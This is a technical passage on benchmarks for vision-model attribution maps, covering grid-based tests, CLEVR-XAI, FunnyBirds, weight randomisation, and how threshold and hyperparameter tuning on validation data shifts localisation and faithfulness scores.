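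Grids are also unlike anything in the training data, so a network that classifies each photograph with high confidence may not process it the same way when four are shown together. The change is bigger for a ViT. If the cells stay at 224 pixels, a 2 by 2 grid has 784 patches instead of 196, and the network needs position embeddings for all of them.

Researchers continue to use the test. *How to Probe* (2025) applies it to explanation methods for both vision transformers and convolutional networks. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines it with random noise on the input to see which attributions persist. On ResNet18, LRP did best among input-layer maps. Grad-CAM scored highest among final-layer maps, except on ViT-B/16.

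### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues altered the network so that only one photograph in a 2×2 grid can affect the score for its class. Their DiFull test (for "fully disconnected") passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own copy of the classification layers. The score for the top-left class comes only from the top-left copy, and every weight that would link another cell to it is zero. Changing pixels in the other three cells therefore cannot change the score, so any attribution there is wrong. Blacking out those cells would give a weaker guarantee, since a network can still respond to the shape and position of a black square.

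DiPart passes the whole grid through the convolutional layers together and separates only the final pooling by cell. The separation is partial because a unit near a cell's border can still receive input from the neighbouring cell.

In both tests, the bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one. This helps identify methods that highlight everything that looks like the class, whether or not it affected the score.

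The original study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), by the same three researchers, used VGG11 and ResNet18, which are smaller versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It computed maps with respect to the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, with 2,000 maps per method in each test. Rao and colleagues later extended the study to LRP and five more convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and found the same trends.

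Three of the methods have not been described yet. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Occlusion slides a blank square over the image and records how the score changes. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and rates pixels as more important if the score tends to be high when they are visible.

| Method | Grid game, map at the input | Grid game, map at the last layer | DiFull |
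|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Near chance | High | Near-perfect at all layers |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | High | Poor at the input; lower than in the grid game at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Lower | Higher | Good, slightly worse at late layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| LRP (VGG19 and ResNet152) | High | High | Near-perfect at all layers |

Researchers normally compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient methods at the pixels. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from this difference, because Integrated Gradients and gradient × input localise about as well as Grad-CAM when they are also computed at the last convolutional layer. A map from that layer explains only the final steps of the network, which is easier than explaining the whole network.

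When a class is repeated in the grid, Grad-CAM wrongly highlights the second object because it applies each feature map's average gradient to the entire map. In DiFull, the gradient of the top-left score is zero outside the top-left cell. But if that cell and another corner both contain a butterfly, and a feature map responds to butterflies, Grad-CAM highlights both. With equal responses in the two corners and none elsewhere, the localisation score would be 0.5. Layer-CAM avoids this error by weighting each position by its own gradient.

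Gradient methods get near-perfect DiFull scores, but they can hardly fail the test because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. Rao and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. The test can show that attribution in the wrong cell is an error, but not whether attribution inside the right cell is in the right place.

Blurring an Integrated Gradients map improved its grid score on both networks in the original study. On VGG11, a very wide blur made this input-level map score higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The networks differed on gradient × input, where blurring helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. The researchers suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that recentres each feature around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. ResNet18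 uses batch normalisation, but the standard VGG11 does not. Blurring also failed to help on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. This is unusually clear evidence that a component of the backbone, rather than the method or the metric, can change a localisation score.

LRP had the best results overall, but those results depended on its settings. When γ, the extra weight on positive contributions, was 0.01 or below, the maps localised poorly, especially at the input. Rao and colleagues think the successful settings work by carrying the signs from the last layer down to the pixels unchanged. However, the maps from these settings leave out negative contributions in the intermediate layers.

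They also showed how to make LRP fail DiFull completely. They added a layer with two extra neurons that both collect the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network computes the same function as before. The version of LRP that follows only positive contributions cannot account for the cancellation, so it sends nearly all the relevance into cells that have no effect on the score. This illustrates the complaint by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP depends on how a network is built. The example shows a limit on what LRP can guarantee, but it is not evidence of how LRP usually behaves, because nobody would build a classifier this way by accident.

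One objection to DiFull is that it explains a different network from the one people use. DiPart partly addresses this, since it stays closer to the ordinary network and gave very similar results. The convolutional filters and classification weights are also unchanged. A vision transformer would need more changes, because every self-attention layer mixes information from all the patches. Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left transformers for future work.

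### Questions about known objects

CLEVR-XAI does not alter the network and uses a task in which the question determines the relevant object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" The scene has only one tiny cyan sphere, so the mask for this question covers that object alone.

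The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve counting or comparing several objects. Complex questions have no single correct mask, so Arras and colleagues made several from the objects that a program would select while computing the answer.

They tested ten methods on one model, a Relation Network, which combines a four-layer convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The benchmark therefore compares methods but not backbones. These are average results for the simple questions that it got right:

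| Method | Attribution on the target | Rank accuracy on the target | Attribution on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The network could still use something outside the mask. Shadows are the most likely candidate, because the masks exclude them but they might reveal an object's shape. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The share of LRP's attribution on the target rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, and the share for Integrated Gradients stayed about the same, which suggests that shadows don't matter much.

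These numbers are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself. The choice mattered most for Integrated Gradients, whose share on the target was only 0.27 with a black baseline image. The 0.71 in the table comes from a grey baseline set to the average colour of the training images. Pixels that match the baseline get no attribution, and the grey floor nearly matches the grey baseline. Part of the 0.97 for "any object" must therefore come from this match, which would be absent in a photograph with a varied background.

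Grad-CAM does well in the grid game but comes last here. Target size probably explains some of this, since a grid cell fills a quarter of the picture and many of the shapes are tiny. For targets of at least 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, matching the plain gradient. But the share of its attribution that falls on the target rises only to 0.29, while the next lowest method gets 0.42. Arras and colleagues blame the averaging of gradients over the whole image, the same step that causes the error in DiFull.

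The benchmark loses some of its precision when researchers change the task. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) reuses the scenes for ResNet-18, which takes an image but no question. Without the question, the same scene can have different correct answers, and a plain classifier reached only about 58% accuracy. The researchers therefore kept only scenes where at least 60% of the objects share a material and trained the network to recognise it. Accuracy rose to 91.5%, but the masks now cover all the objects, so the score can't show whether a map picks out the ones that decided the answer. A map of generally important pixels, computed from the whole training set, also scored higher than a version adjusted to each image. The researchers attribute this to objects of the dominant material tending to occupy similar places from scene to scene.

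### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the network used instead of deducing it from the task. Its dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 cartoon-like bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers render the images from 3D models, so they can produce the same bird without its beak and record how much the class score falls. Half of the training images have randomly chosen parts missing, so the training data already includes birds without beaks. This answers the usual complaint that deletion tests use images with holes in them, which were absent from the network's training data.

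VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 all reached at least 98% accuracy after training on the birds. Removing a background object lowered the class score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases. In this experiment, that result directly supports the assumption behind object masks that the evidence lies on the object.

Two of their scores are especially useful for comparing backbones. Single deletion adds up the attribution on each of the five parts and compares the order of these sums with the order of the score drops. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image n,

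$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

so 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the same order in every image. Target sensitivity tests whether a map depends on the class. It takes two other species, one that shares, say, the beak and tail of the bird in the picture and one that shares its wings and feet. The beak and tail should get more attribution in the map for the first species than in the map for the second, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. Random maps would score 0.5.

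| Method | SD: VGG-16 | SD: ResNet-50 | SD: ViT-B/16 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.76 | – | – | – |
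| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.74 | – | – | 0.95 |

Whether the ViT is harder to explain than the convolutional networks depends on the method. Integrated Gradients does about as well on the ViT as on VGG-16, and RISE orders the parts better on the ViT than on VGG-16 or ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has the lowest SD for three of the four methods tested on all three networks.

Grad-CAM on the ViT is unusual because it orders the parts fairly well, with an SD of 0.70, but its target sensitivity of 0.48 is no better than chance. The maps apparently show which parts of the bird matter in general, but not which species those parts support. An object mask would not reveal this fault, since every part lies on the bird. Attention rollout has a higher SD than Integrated Gradients, but it has no target sensitivity to measure because it ignores the class by design.

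Small differences in the table shouldn't count for much. When Hesse and colleagues trained a second copy of each network, the ViT's results for two gradient methods changed by up to 0.03 in SD and 0.06 in target sensitivity. The differences for Grad-CAM are far larger, although the team did not run this check on Grad-CAM.

The signs of the attributions also matter. Taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients lowered target sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG-16, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the ViT. If the effect carries over to photographs, taking absolute values in both 2026 comparisons on ImageNet-S removes class information from signed maps, perhaps more on the ViT.

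Removing one part at a time can't capture interactions between parts, such as when a network needs the beak only if the tail is hidden. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification and point out that an attribution map also gives each region a single number. There is also more than one way to turn an explanation into part scores. For networks whose explanations come from comparing image patches with stored prototypes, Hesse and colleagues gave the whole bounding box of each matching patch one value. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) instead adds up a similarity map inside each part's exact mask.

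Cartoon birds and coloured shapes look very different from photographs, so results on them may not apply to ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic backgrounds and textures and found that their results barely changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also argue that a method should at least be able to explain a network in a simple, controlled world, and they recommend testing on natural images as well. Their argument seems fair when a method fails, because if it can't tell two species of cartoon bird apart, there is little reason to trust it on photographs. But success on cartoon birds doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

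*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to real images, using chest X-rays in which experts have drawn boxes around findings. An editing model alters the region inside the box, and the benchmark keeps a case only if the edit shows that the region drives the vision-language model's answer. This removes cases where the expert and the vision-language model relied on different evidence. The model may still have used something outside the box, so a faithful map could score below 1. The procedure also needs a good editing model, and chest X-rays are so far the only medical images with both public expert annotations and a public model for such local edits.

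### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no annotation. It assumes that an explanation of a trained network should change if the training is undone. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each step. If the map for "cat" still looks the same when the network can no longer recognise cats, it can't depend on much that the network learned. Edge-like maps can fail this check because the cat's outlines are in the picture whatever the weights are.

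Passing the check is much weaker evidence. A program could pass without explaining anything by using the weights as the seed for a random pattern, which would change completely with every new set of weights.

The results on CLEVR-XAI also differ from those of the randomisation check. Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the check, while guided backpropagation failed. On CLEVR-XAI, however, guided backpropagation put 58% of its attribution on the right object, compared with 49% for the gradient and 9% for Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues suspect that the results differ because randomised networks are too far from the prediction that the map should explain.

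Guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in the photograph from the Grad-CAM paper, yet it can highlight the cyan sphere that a question asks about. These results may contradict each other less than they seem to. An ordinary classifier, as Arras and colleagues note, processes the image in almost the same way for every class until the last layer. In the Relation Network, the question changes the processing much earlier. A method that mainly shows which features are active could therefore find the right object in CLEVR-XAI and still fail to separate two classes in a photograph.

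Localisation and randomisation checks also catch different faults. *READ* (2026) tested attribution methods on VideoMamba-S, a video classifier, using 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects. Randomising the weights substantially changed every method's maps, so this check gave no reason to reject any of them. The experiment also included a map that marks the centre of the frame whatever the video, model or class. This map got substantial localisation scores, but it would fail the randomisation check because it does not depend on the weights.

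If a map fails a randomisation test because it hardly changes, the calculation behind it may still have changed a lot. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a collection of paths from the output to the pixels and measures how far the paths in a trained network differ from those in a randomised one. The difference can be clear even where the two maps look alike, because a map shows only how much attribution arrives at each pixel, not how it got there.

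## What does choosing settings on validation data do to the scores?

In the sixteen-pixel example, IoU is 0.40 if the threshold keeps pixels with values of at least half the maximum, and 0.80 if it keeps pixels with values of at least 1. The classifier, the map and the object mask are the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the threshold. Attribution methods also have settings, such as which layer to use or how much noise to add, that change the map before scoring. The threshold and these settings together make up the operating point. Two studies, or two networks in one study, can get different scores just because researchers chose their operating points differently.

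### Fixed thresholds and scores without thresholds

The simplest policy is to apply one rule to every map. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, scale each map to the range 0 to 1 and threshold it at 0.5. Chefer and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, threshold each map at its own mean. Using the same rule for every map still suits some maps better than others. For example, a threshold at half the maximum keeps very little of a map with one sharp peak, even if all its pixels are in the right order.

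Average precision avoids the choice by using every threshold in turn. As the threshold falls, more pixels pass it. Precision P is the share of those pixels that lie on the object, and recall R is the share of the object's pixels that have passed. Average precision adds up the precision at each step l, weighted by the recall gained there:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_l P_l\,(R_l - R_{l-1})$$

In the example, the corner pixel ranks first and adds nothing, because it isn't on the object. The four object pixels follow with precisions of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and each adds a quarter of the recall, so the average precision is 0.68. Rescaling the map wouldn't change this number, since only the order of the pixels matters.

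Chefer and colleagues reported average precision and IoU for a ViT-B/16 on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with masks. Attention rollout and "partial LRP", which takes relevance from a single attention layer, had nearly the same average precision, at 84.8% and 84.7%. With the threshold at the mean, IoU was 55.4% for rollout and 57.9% for partial LRP. The two methods order the pixels about equally well, so the gap in IoU probably comes from how their values are spread around the mean.

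Average precision doesn't help someone who needs an outline or box. They have to choose a threshold, and the obvious way is to try several on annotated images kept separate from the test images.

### Why tuning needs annotated images

Researchers in weakly supervised object localisation ran into this problem early. They train a classifier on class labels alone and then use its maps to find objects. Their basic method is class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM weights the last feature maps by the classifier's weights for the class. Later methods tried to make the maps cover more of each object, and their published scores rose year after year.

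Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that class labels can't determine where an object ends. Suppose a map gives every patch of a duck photograph the exact probability that a picture containing such a patch shows a duck. Ducks are usually on water and their feet are seldom visible, so a patch of water may score higher than a patch with feet. If it does, any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. A threshold can recover the object exactly only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the class as every part of the background.

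In practice, researchers supplied the missing information by looking at object locations while they chose their settings. One team picked its threshold after "observing a few qualitative results", and others compared settings on the test images. Choe and colleagues therefore propose allowing a fixed number of annotated validation images, the same ones for every method.

Tuning an attribution method to agree with object masks can also make its maps worse explanations of the classifier. In the duck example, if the classifier uses the water, this tuning will favour settings that hide the water's contribution.

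### What happened to the gains under equal tuning

To keep a fixed threshold from favouring some methods, Choe and colleagues introduced two scores. MaxBoxAcc is for datasets with bounding boxes. For a threshold t, it takes the largest connected region of pixels that pass, draws the tightest box around it and counts a success if the IoU with the annotated box B is at least 0.5. It then reports the success rate at the best threshold:

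$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_t \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{box}_n(t), B_n) \ge 0.5\big]$$

The same t must be used for all N images. In the sixteen-pixel example, with t at the mean, keeping only the largest region raises the IoU from 0.44 to 1. The pixels with values 4, 3 and 2 form one region and the corner forms another. The box around the larger region is exactly the object's box, while the box around all the pixels that pass also includes the corner.

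The second score, PxAP, is for datasets with masks. It is average precision over the pooled pixels of all images, so it still depends on how each map was scaled relative to the others. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) uses scores of this type to rule out any effect of the threshold, but its scaling rule still has a percentile to set, and the researchers chose that percentile using annotated images outside the test set.

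Choe and colleagues then gave CAM and five later methods 30 random settings each, for every combination of three convolutional networks and three datasets. They chose the best setting on annotated validation images, 10,000 of them for ImageNet and 1,000 for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. These are test results in percent, averaged over the three networks:

| Method | ImageNet (boxes) | CUB (boxes) | OpenImages (masks) | Mean |
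|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek, the best later method | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Blob at the centre of every picture | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| Localiser trained on the validation images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

Earlier papers had reported progress from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, using a measure that also requires the predicted class to be correct. Under equal tuning, the best later method beat CAM by 0.2 points, and this lead depended on the network. On CUB, Hide-and-Seek gained 5.2 points on a modified VGG and 4.9 on ResNet-50 but lost 4.4 on Inception.

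Much of the earlier progress came from comparing methods at a fixed threshold. Hide-and-Seek covers random patches of the training images, which makes the classifier use more of each object and spreads the map out. On a photograph of a duck, CAM's map peaks on the face, while the newer methods' maps extend over the body. The broader map gives a better box at a fixed threshold, often 0.2, but the boxes are about equally good when each method uses its best threshold. Differences in training and in how much each team had looked at annotations also contributed to the earlier progress.

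The table's last row gives the scores of a simple network trained directly on the validation images, which indicate how much location information those images contain. This network beat every method that used the images only for tuning, by more than 20 points on the bird images. Tuning on masks or boxes is therefore a weak form of training on them.

The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), changed the evaluation protocol again. It used the final checkpoint instead of the best one, because localisation accuracy fluctuates early in training and picking the best checkpoint partly selects for noise. It also changed the scores, for example by averaging box accuracy over three IoU thresholds instead of using one. Under this protocol, no later method beat CAM on the overall mean. Hide-and-Seek went from 0.2 points ahead of CAM to 1.4 points behind, which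 suggests that its earlier lead was not reliable.

### Thresholds fitted on the test images

MaxBoxAcc has an obvious weakness, which is that it finds its best threshold using the test boxes. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that this breaks the rules of weak supervision, and adds a comparison on separate bird photographs. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much the practice inflates the scores. They chose each method's settings on validation boxes and then took the threshold either from the test boxes or from the validation boxes:

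| Method and network | CUB, test threshold | CUB, validation threshold | ImageNet, test threshold | ImageNet, validation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| ADL, ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| SAT, DeiT-S | 91.3 | 90.9 | 70.1 | 69.5 |

ADL is one of the later convolutional methods, and SAT is a method for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Most of the differences are around a point or less, as expected, because the threshold is a single number and a thousand or more annotated images are enough to set it quite precisely.

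Inaccurate annotations lower accuracy far more. Murtaza and colleagues also replaced the hand-drawn validation boxes with automatic ones. Boxes from Selective Search, an older algorithm that merges similar regions, had a mean IoU of only 0.40 with the real boxes on CUB. CAM's accuracy fell from 69.2% with hand-drawn boxes to 22.8% when Selective Search boxes determined both the settings and the threshold. It was 61.2% when they determined only the settings and test boxes determined the threshold, so the threshold was more sensitive to bad boxes. Boxes made with CLIP had a mean IoU of 0.69 and gave 68.0%, close to the result from hand-drawn boxes.

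Choosing the model by its classification accuracy, which needs no bounding boxes, gave a localisation score of 29.4%. Localisation on CUB peaks early in training and then declines while classification is still improving, so the checkpoint that classifies best tends to localise badly. This also matters when comparing backbones, because developers normally release the checkpoint that classifies best.

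### Settings that change the map itself

AL, the pointing game and top-k intersection don't need a threshold, but a researcher can still tune the method that makes the map. Su and Luo's BiCAM combines attention weights and gradients from the later layers of a ViT. One setting is a temperature that flattens the attention weights. On PASCAL VOC 2012, with ViT-B/16, IoU was 0.105 at a temperature of 1, 0.370 at 2 and 0.206 at 3. IoU also varied with the number of layers used. It was 0.209 with the last four of the twelve layers, 0.370 with the last eight and 0.284 with all twelve.

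Su and Luo chose a temperature of 2 and eight layers, and the score those settings got in tuning, 0.370, is also their main result for VOC. The next best method, AGCAM, scored 0.356. The lead of 0.014 is hard to interpret because they chose the settings on the same data they used for the result, and one step in temperature changes the score by more than 0.16. BiCAM also leads by about 0.02 on ImageNet and COCO, so tuning on VOC probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

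With the threshold fixed at 0.5, raising the temperature from 2 to 3 increased precision but reduced recall from 0.59 to 0.26, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost IoU. The temperature of 3 gave the best faithfulness score, 0.490 against 0.463 at 2, so someone tuning for faithfulness would have chosen a different map.

### The Routing Game and its temperature

*Playing the Network Backward* provides a much larger test of the same conflict. Its main method, the Routing Game (RG), is an adapted form of LRP's αβ-rule that raises each input's contribution to a power before dividing up the relevance. If $c_i$ is the size of input i's contribution, compared only with others of the same sign, and τ is the temperature, then input i receives the share

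$$p_i = \frac{c_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_h c_h^{1/\tau}}$$

Two inputs that contribute 8 and 2 get shares of 0.80 and 0.20 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.4 the shares are 0.97 and 0.03, and at τ = 2 they are 0.67 and 0.33. A low temperature therefore sends nearly all the relevance along the strongest connections. The effect compounds across layers, so the final map is much sharper.

The name comes from the derivation, which treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes from the output towards the pixels. On a network with ReLU activations, a temperature of τ = 1 gives exactly the αβ-rule. The default uses this temperature, with α = 2, β = 1 and a stabiliser ε of 0.5. The stabiliser and any bias term take a share of the relevance at each neuron, so neurons with weak inputs pass less of it on.

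On ViT-B/16, RG treats the attention weights as fixed. It also has two noise settings. One sets how much image noise to assume, and the other reduces attention to patches whose attention scores would vary a lot under that noise. Eight temperatures, four values of ε and 21 distinct combinations of the two noise settings make 672 configurations.

### One choice for localisation, another for faithfulness

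The experimenters took 50 classes from ImageNet-S and set aside one image per class for validation, which left 565 test images. They tried 2,021 configurations of all methods on the validation images, using ViT-B/16, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Within each method, they ranked the configurations separately by AL, pointing game and top-k intersection, and chose the one with the lowest sum of ranks. They then repeated the selection with three faithfulness scores. The main test included only the chosen configurations, the defaults and the methods without tunable settings.

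Two of the faithfulness scores come from pixel flipping, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value, about 1% of the image at a time. The version in the table below averages the class score over the first fifth of these steps. Lower is better, because it means the map gave high scores to pixels the classifier needed. Maximum sensitivity, which played no part in the selection, measures stability. It is the largest relative change in the map across 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so lower is again better.

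These are test results for ViT-B/16. AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also passes relevance through the softmax in attention:

| Method and choice | AL | Pointing game | Top-k | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG, chosen for localisation | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| RG, chosen for faithfulness | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 6.78 | 0.257 |
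| RG, default | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| AttnLRP, chosen for localisation | 0.644 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| AttnLRP, chosen for faithfulness | 0.629 | 0.850 | 0.798 | 6.12 | 0.416 |

On the same network and images, RG's AL is 0.711 when its settings are tuned for localisation and 0.509 when they are tuned for faithfulness. The best baseline AL is 0.644, shared by AttnLRP and LRP-γ, so whether RG localises better than AttnLRP depends on how RG's settings are chosen. AttnLRP changes much less, losing only 0.015 in AL when it is tuned for faithfulness instead of localisation.

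The validation ranks also show this conflict, since the RG configuration chosen for faithfulness was far from the best for localisation, and vice versa. Among the 672 configurations, the one chosen for faithfulness had a localisation rank-sum of 1,156, an average rank of about 385. The one chosen for localisation had a faithfulness rank-sum of 788, an average rank of about 263.

At least two things could explain why the sharper map does worse in pixel flipping. It may leave out background that the classifier uses, as the duck example suggests. Or it may put so much weight on a few patches that the order of the remaining pixels, which pixel flipping depends on, is nearly arbitrary. *Playing the Network Backward* leans towards the first explanation, observing that higher temperatures also highlight surroundings that the network used.

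### The same temperature on two networks

The experimenters also varied the temperature alone, keeping RG's other settings at the values chosen for localisation. They ran these sweeps on the test images, but only after the selection was complete:

| Temperature | AL, ViT-B/16 | Pixel flipping, ViT-B/16 | AL, VGG-16 | Pixel flipping, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 | 0.685 | 9.64 |
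| 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.645 | 9.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 7.31 | 0.626 | 9.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 7.00 | 0.633 | 9.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 | 0.643 | 8.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.506 | 7.13 | 0.640 | 9.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.477 | 7.28 | 0.630 | 9.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.461 | 7.42 | 0.618 | 9.25 |

On ViT-B/16, AL falls at every step as the temperature rises, by 0.262 in total. On VGG-16, it falls until the temperature reaches 0.5, rises slightly and then falls again, but its highest and lowest values differ by only 0.067. The choice of temperature can therefore reverse a comparison between the two networks, with ViT-B/16 scoring higher at 0.3 and VGG-16 scoring higher at 1.

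Pixel flipping behaves more consistently and is best at a temperature of 0.7 on both networks. Its values come from raw class scores, so they can't be compared between networks. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 improves both AL and pixel flipping on each network. The two metrics start to conflict below 0.7. On the ViT, each further reduction sharpens the map, raises AL and worsens pixel flipping. On VGG-16, going from 0.7 to 0.5 worsens both metrics, and AL rises well above its earlier level only at 0.3.

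AL was highest at a temperature of 0.3 on both networks. This was the lowest temperature in the grid, so a grid that extended lower might have given a higher AL and changed the headline numbers. Top-k intersection on the ViT, however, peaked at 0.812 at a temperature of 0.5 and dropped to 0.746 at 0.3. The sharpest maps had more of their total attribution on the object but fewer of their 1,000 highest pixels there. Selecting by rank-sum gave a temperature of 0.4, between the two.

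### How far to trust a choice made on 50 images

With 50 validation images, each hit adds 0.02 to the pointing game score. If a method's true hit rate is 0.75, its validation score has a standard error of about 0.06. AL is less noisy because an image can get a partial score. The 95% interval for RG's AL on the 565 test images of the ViT experiment is 0.692 to 0.730. This implies a standard error of about 0.01 on those images and about 0.03 on 50 images.

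LRP-γ on VGG-16 shows what this noise can do. The experimenters tried 30 configurations, and these two won:

| LRP-γ on VGG-16 | Localisation rank-sum, validation | AL, test | Pointing game, test | Top-k, test | Pixel flipping, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for localisation | 13 | 0.601 | 0.692 | 0.704 | 10.07 |
| Chosen for faithfulness | 36 | 0.615 | 0.793 | 0.698 | 7.89 |

The configuration chosen for faithfulness localises better on two of the three scores and nearly ties on the third. In the pointing game, it leads by 57 of the 565 test images. Tuning on the small validation set apparently gave the wrong configuration, so the main comparison understates how well LRP-γ can localise on this network.

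A tie caused a similar problem for LRP-ε, the variant whose only setting is the stabiliser. On VGG-16, ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 had the same localisation rank-sum. The tie-breaking rules, which favour the default, then the configuration with fewer changes from it, then whichever comes first in the grid, selected 0.5. Its test AL is 0.613, compared with 0.639 for ε = 1. RG's lead over the best baseline on VGG-16 is 0.072 with ε = 0.5 and 0.046 with ε = 1, so more than a third of the reported lead depended on how the tie was broken.

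The confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of validation set, because the experimenters computed them by resampling the test images with each configuration held fixed. For the LRP-γ configuration chosen for localisation, the pointing-game interval is 0.655 to 0.729. Another validation set might have led to a score of 0.793, well above that range.

Rank-sums are somewhat arbitrary because they ignore the size of a difference. A configuration gains one rank over its neighbour whether it wins by 0.001 or 0.05 in AL. If a grid contains many near-duplicates, a tiny change in a configuration's score can lower it by dozens of ranks.

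### Unequal grids

The number of configurations also differed between methods. On ViT-B/16, plain gradients and the method of Chefer and colleagues had one each, SmoothGrad had 3, AttnLRP 11, LRP-γ 15 and RG 672. Across the three networks, RG accounted for 1,760 of the 2,021 configurations, or 87%.

With a larger grid, chance inflates the best validation score more. Suppose all the configurations of a method are equally good and their validation scores have independent errors with standard deviation s. The best of 3 scores will then exceed the true value by about 0.85s on average, the best of 15 by 1.7s and the best of 672 by 3.1s. In practice the excess is smaller, because neighbouring configurations give similar maps and all of them are scored on the same 50 images.

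This excess inflates only the validation score, since the test images had no part in the choice. RG's 0.711 is therefore a fair estimate for that configuration. But the larger grid is more likely to include a configuration that really suits the metric. RG's settings were designed to control how concentrated the map is, and AL is higher when the map is concentrated on the object. Comparing a method that had 672 attempts with a method that had one therefore partly measures tuning effort.

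Noise can't explain RG's improvement on the ViT, though. The default and chosen settings differ by 0.202, several times the validation error, and temperature has the same large effect in the sweep on 565 images. The designers of a method with only one configuration may also have tuned it before publication, and nobody knows how many attempts went into the published defaults.

A bigger validation set is the most direct remedy. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* used between 1,000 and 10,000 validation images, and the ranking of settings hardly changed between validation and test. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged about 0.93, so roughly 96 of every 100 pairs kept their order. High agreement was somewhat easier to reach here because the settings included learning rates from 0.00001 to 1, and it is easy to rank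 a network that failed to train below one that succeeded.

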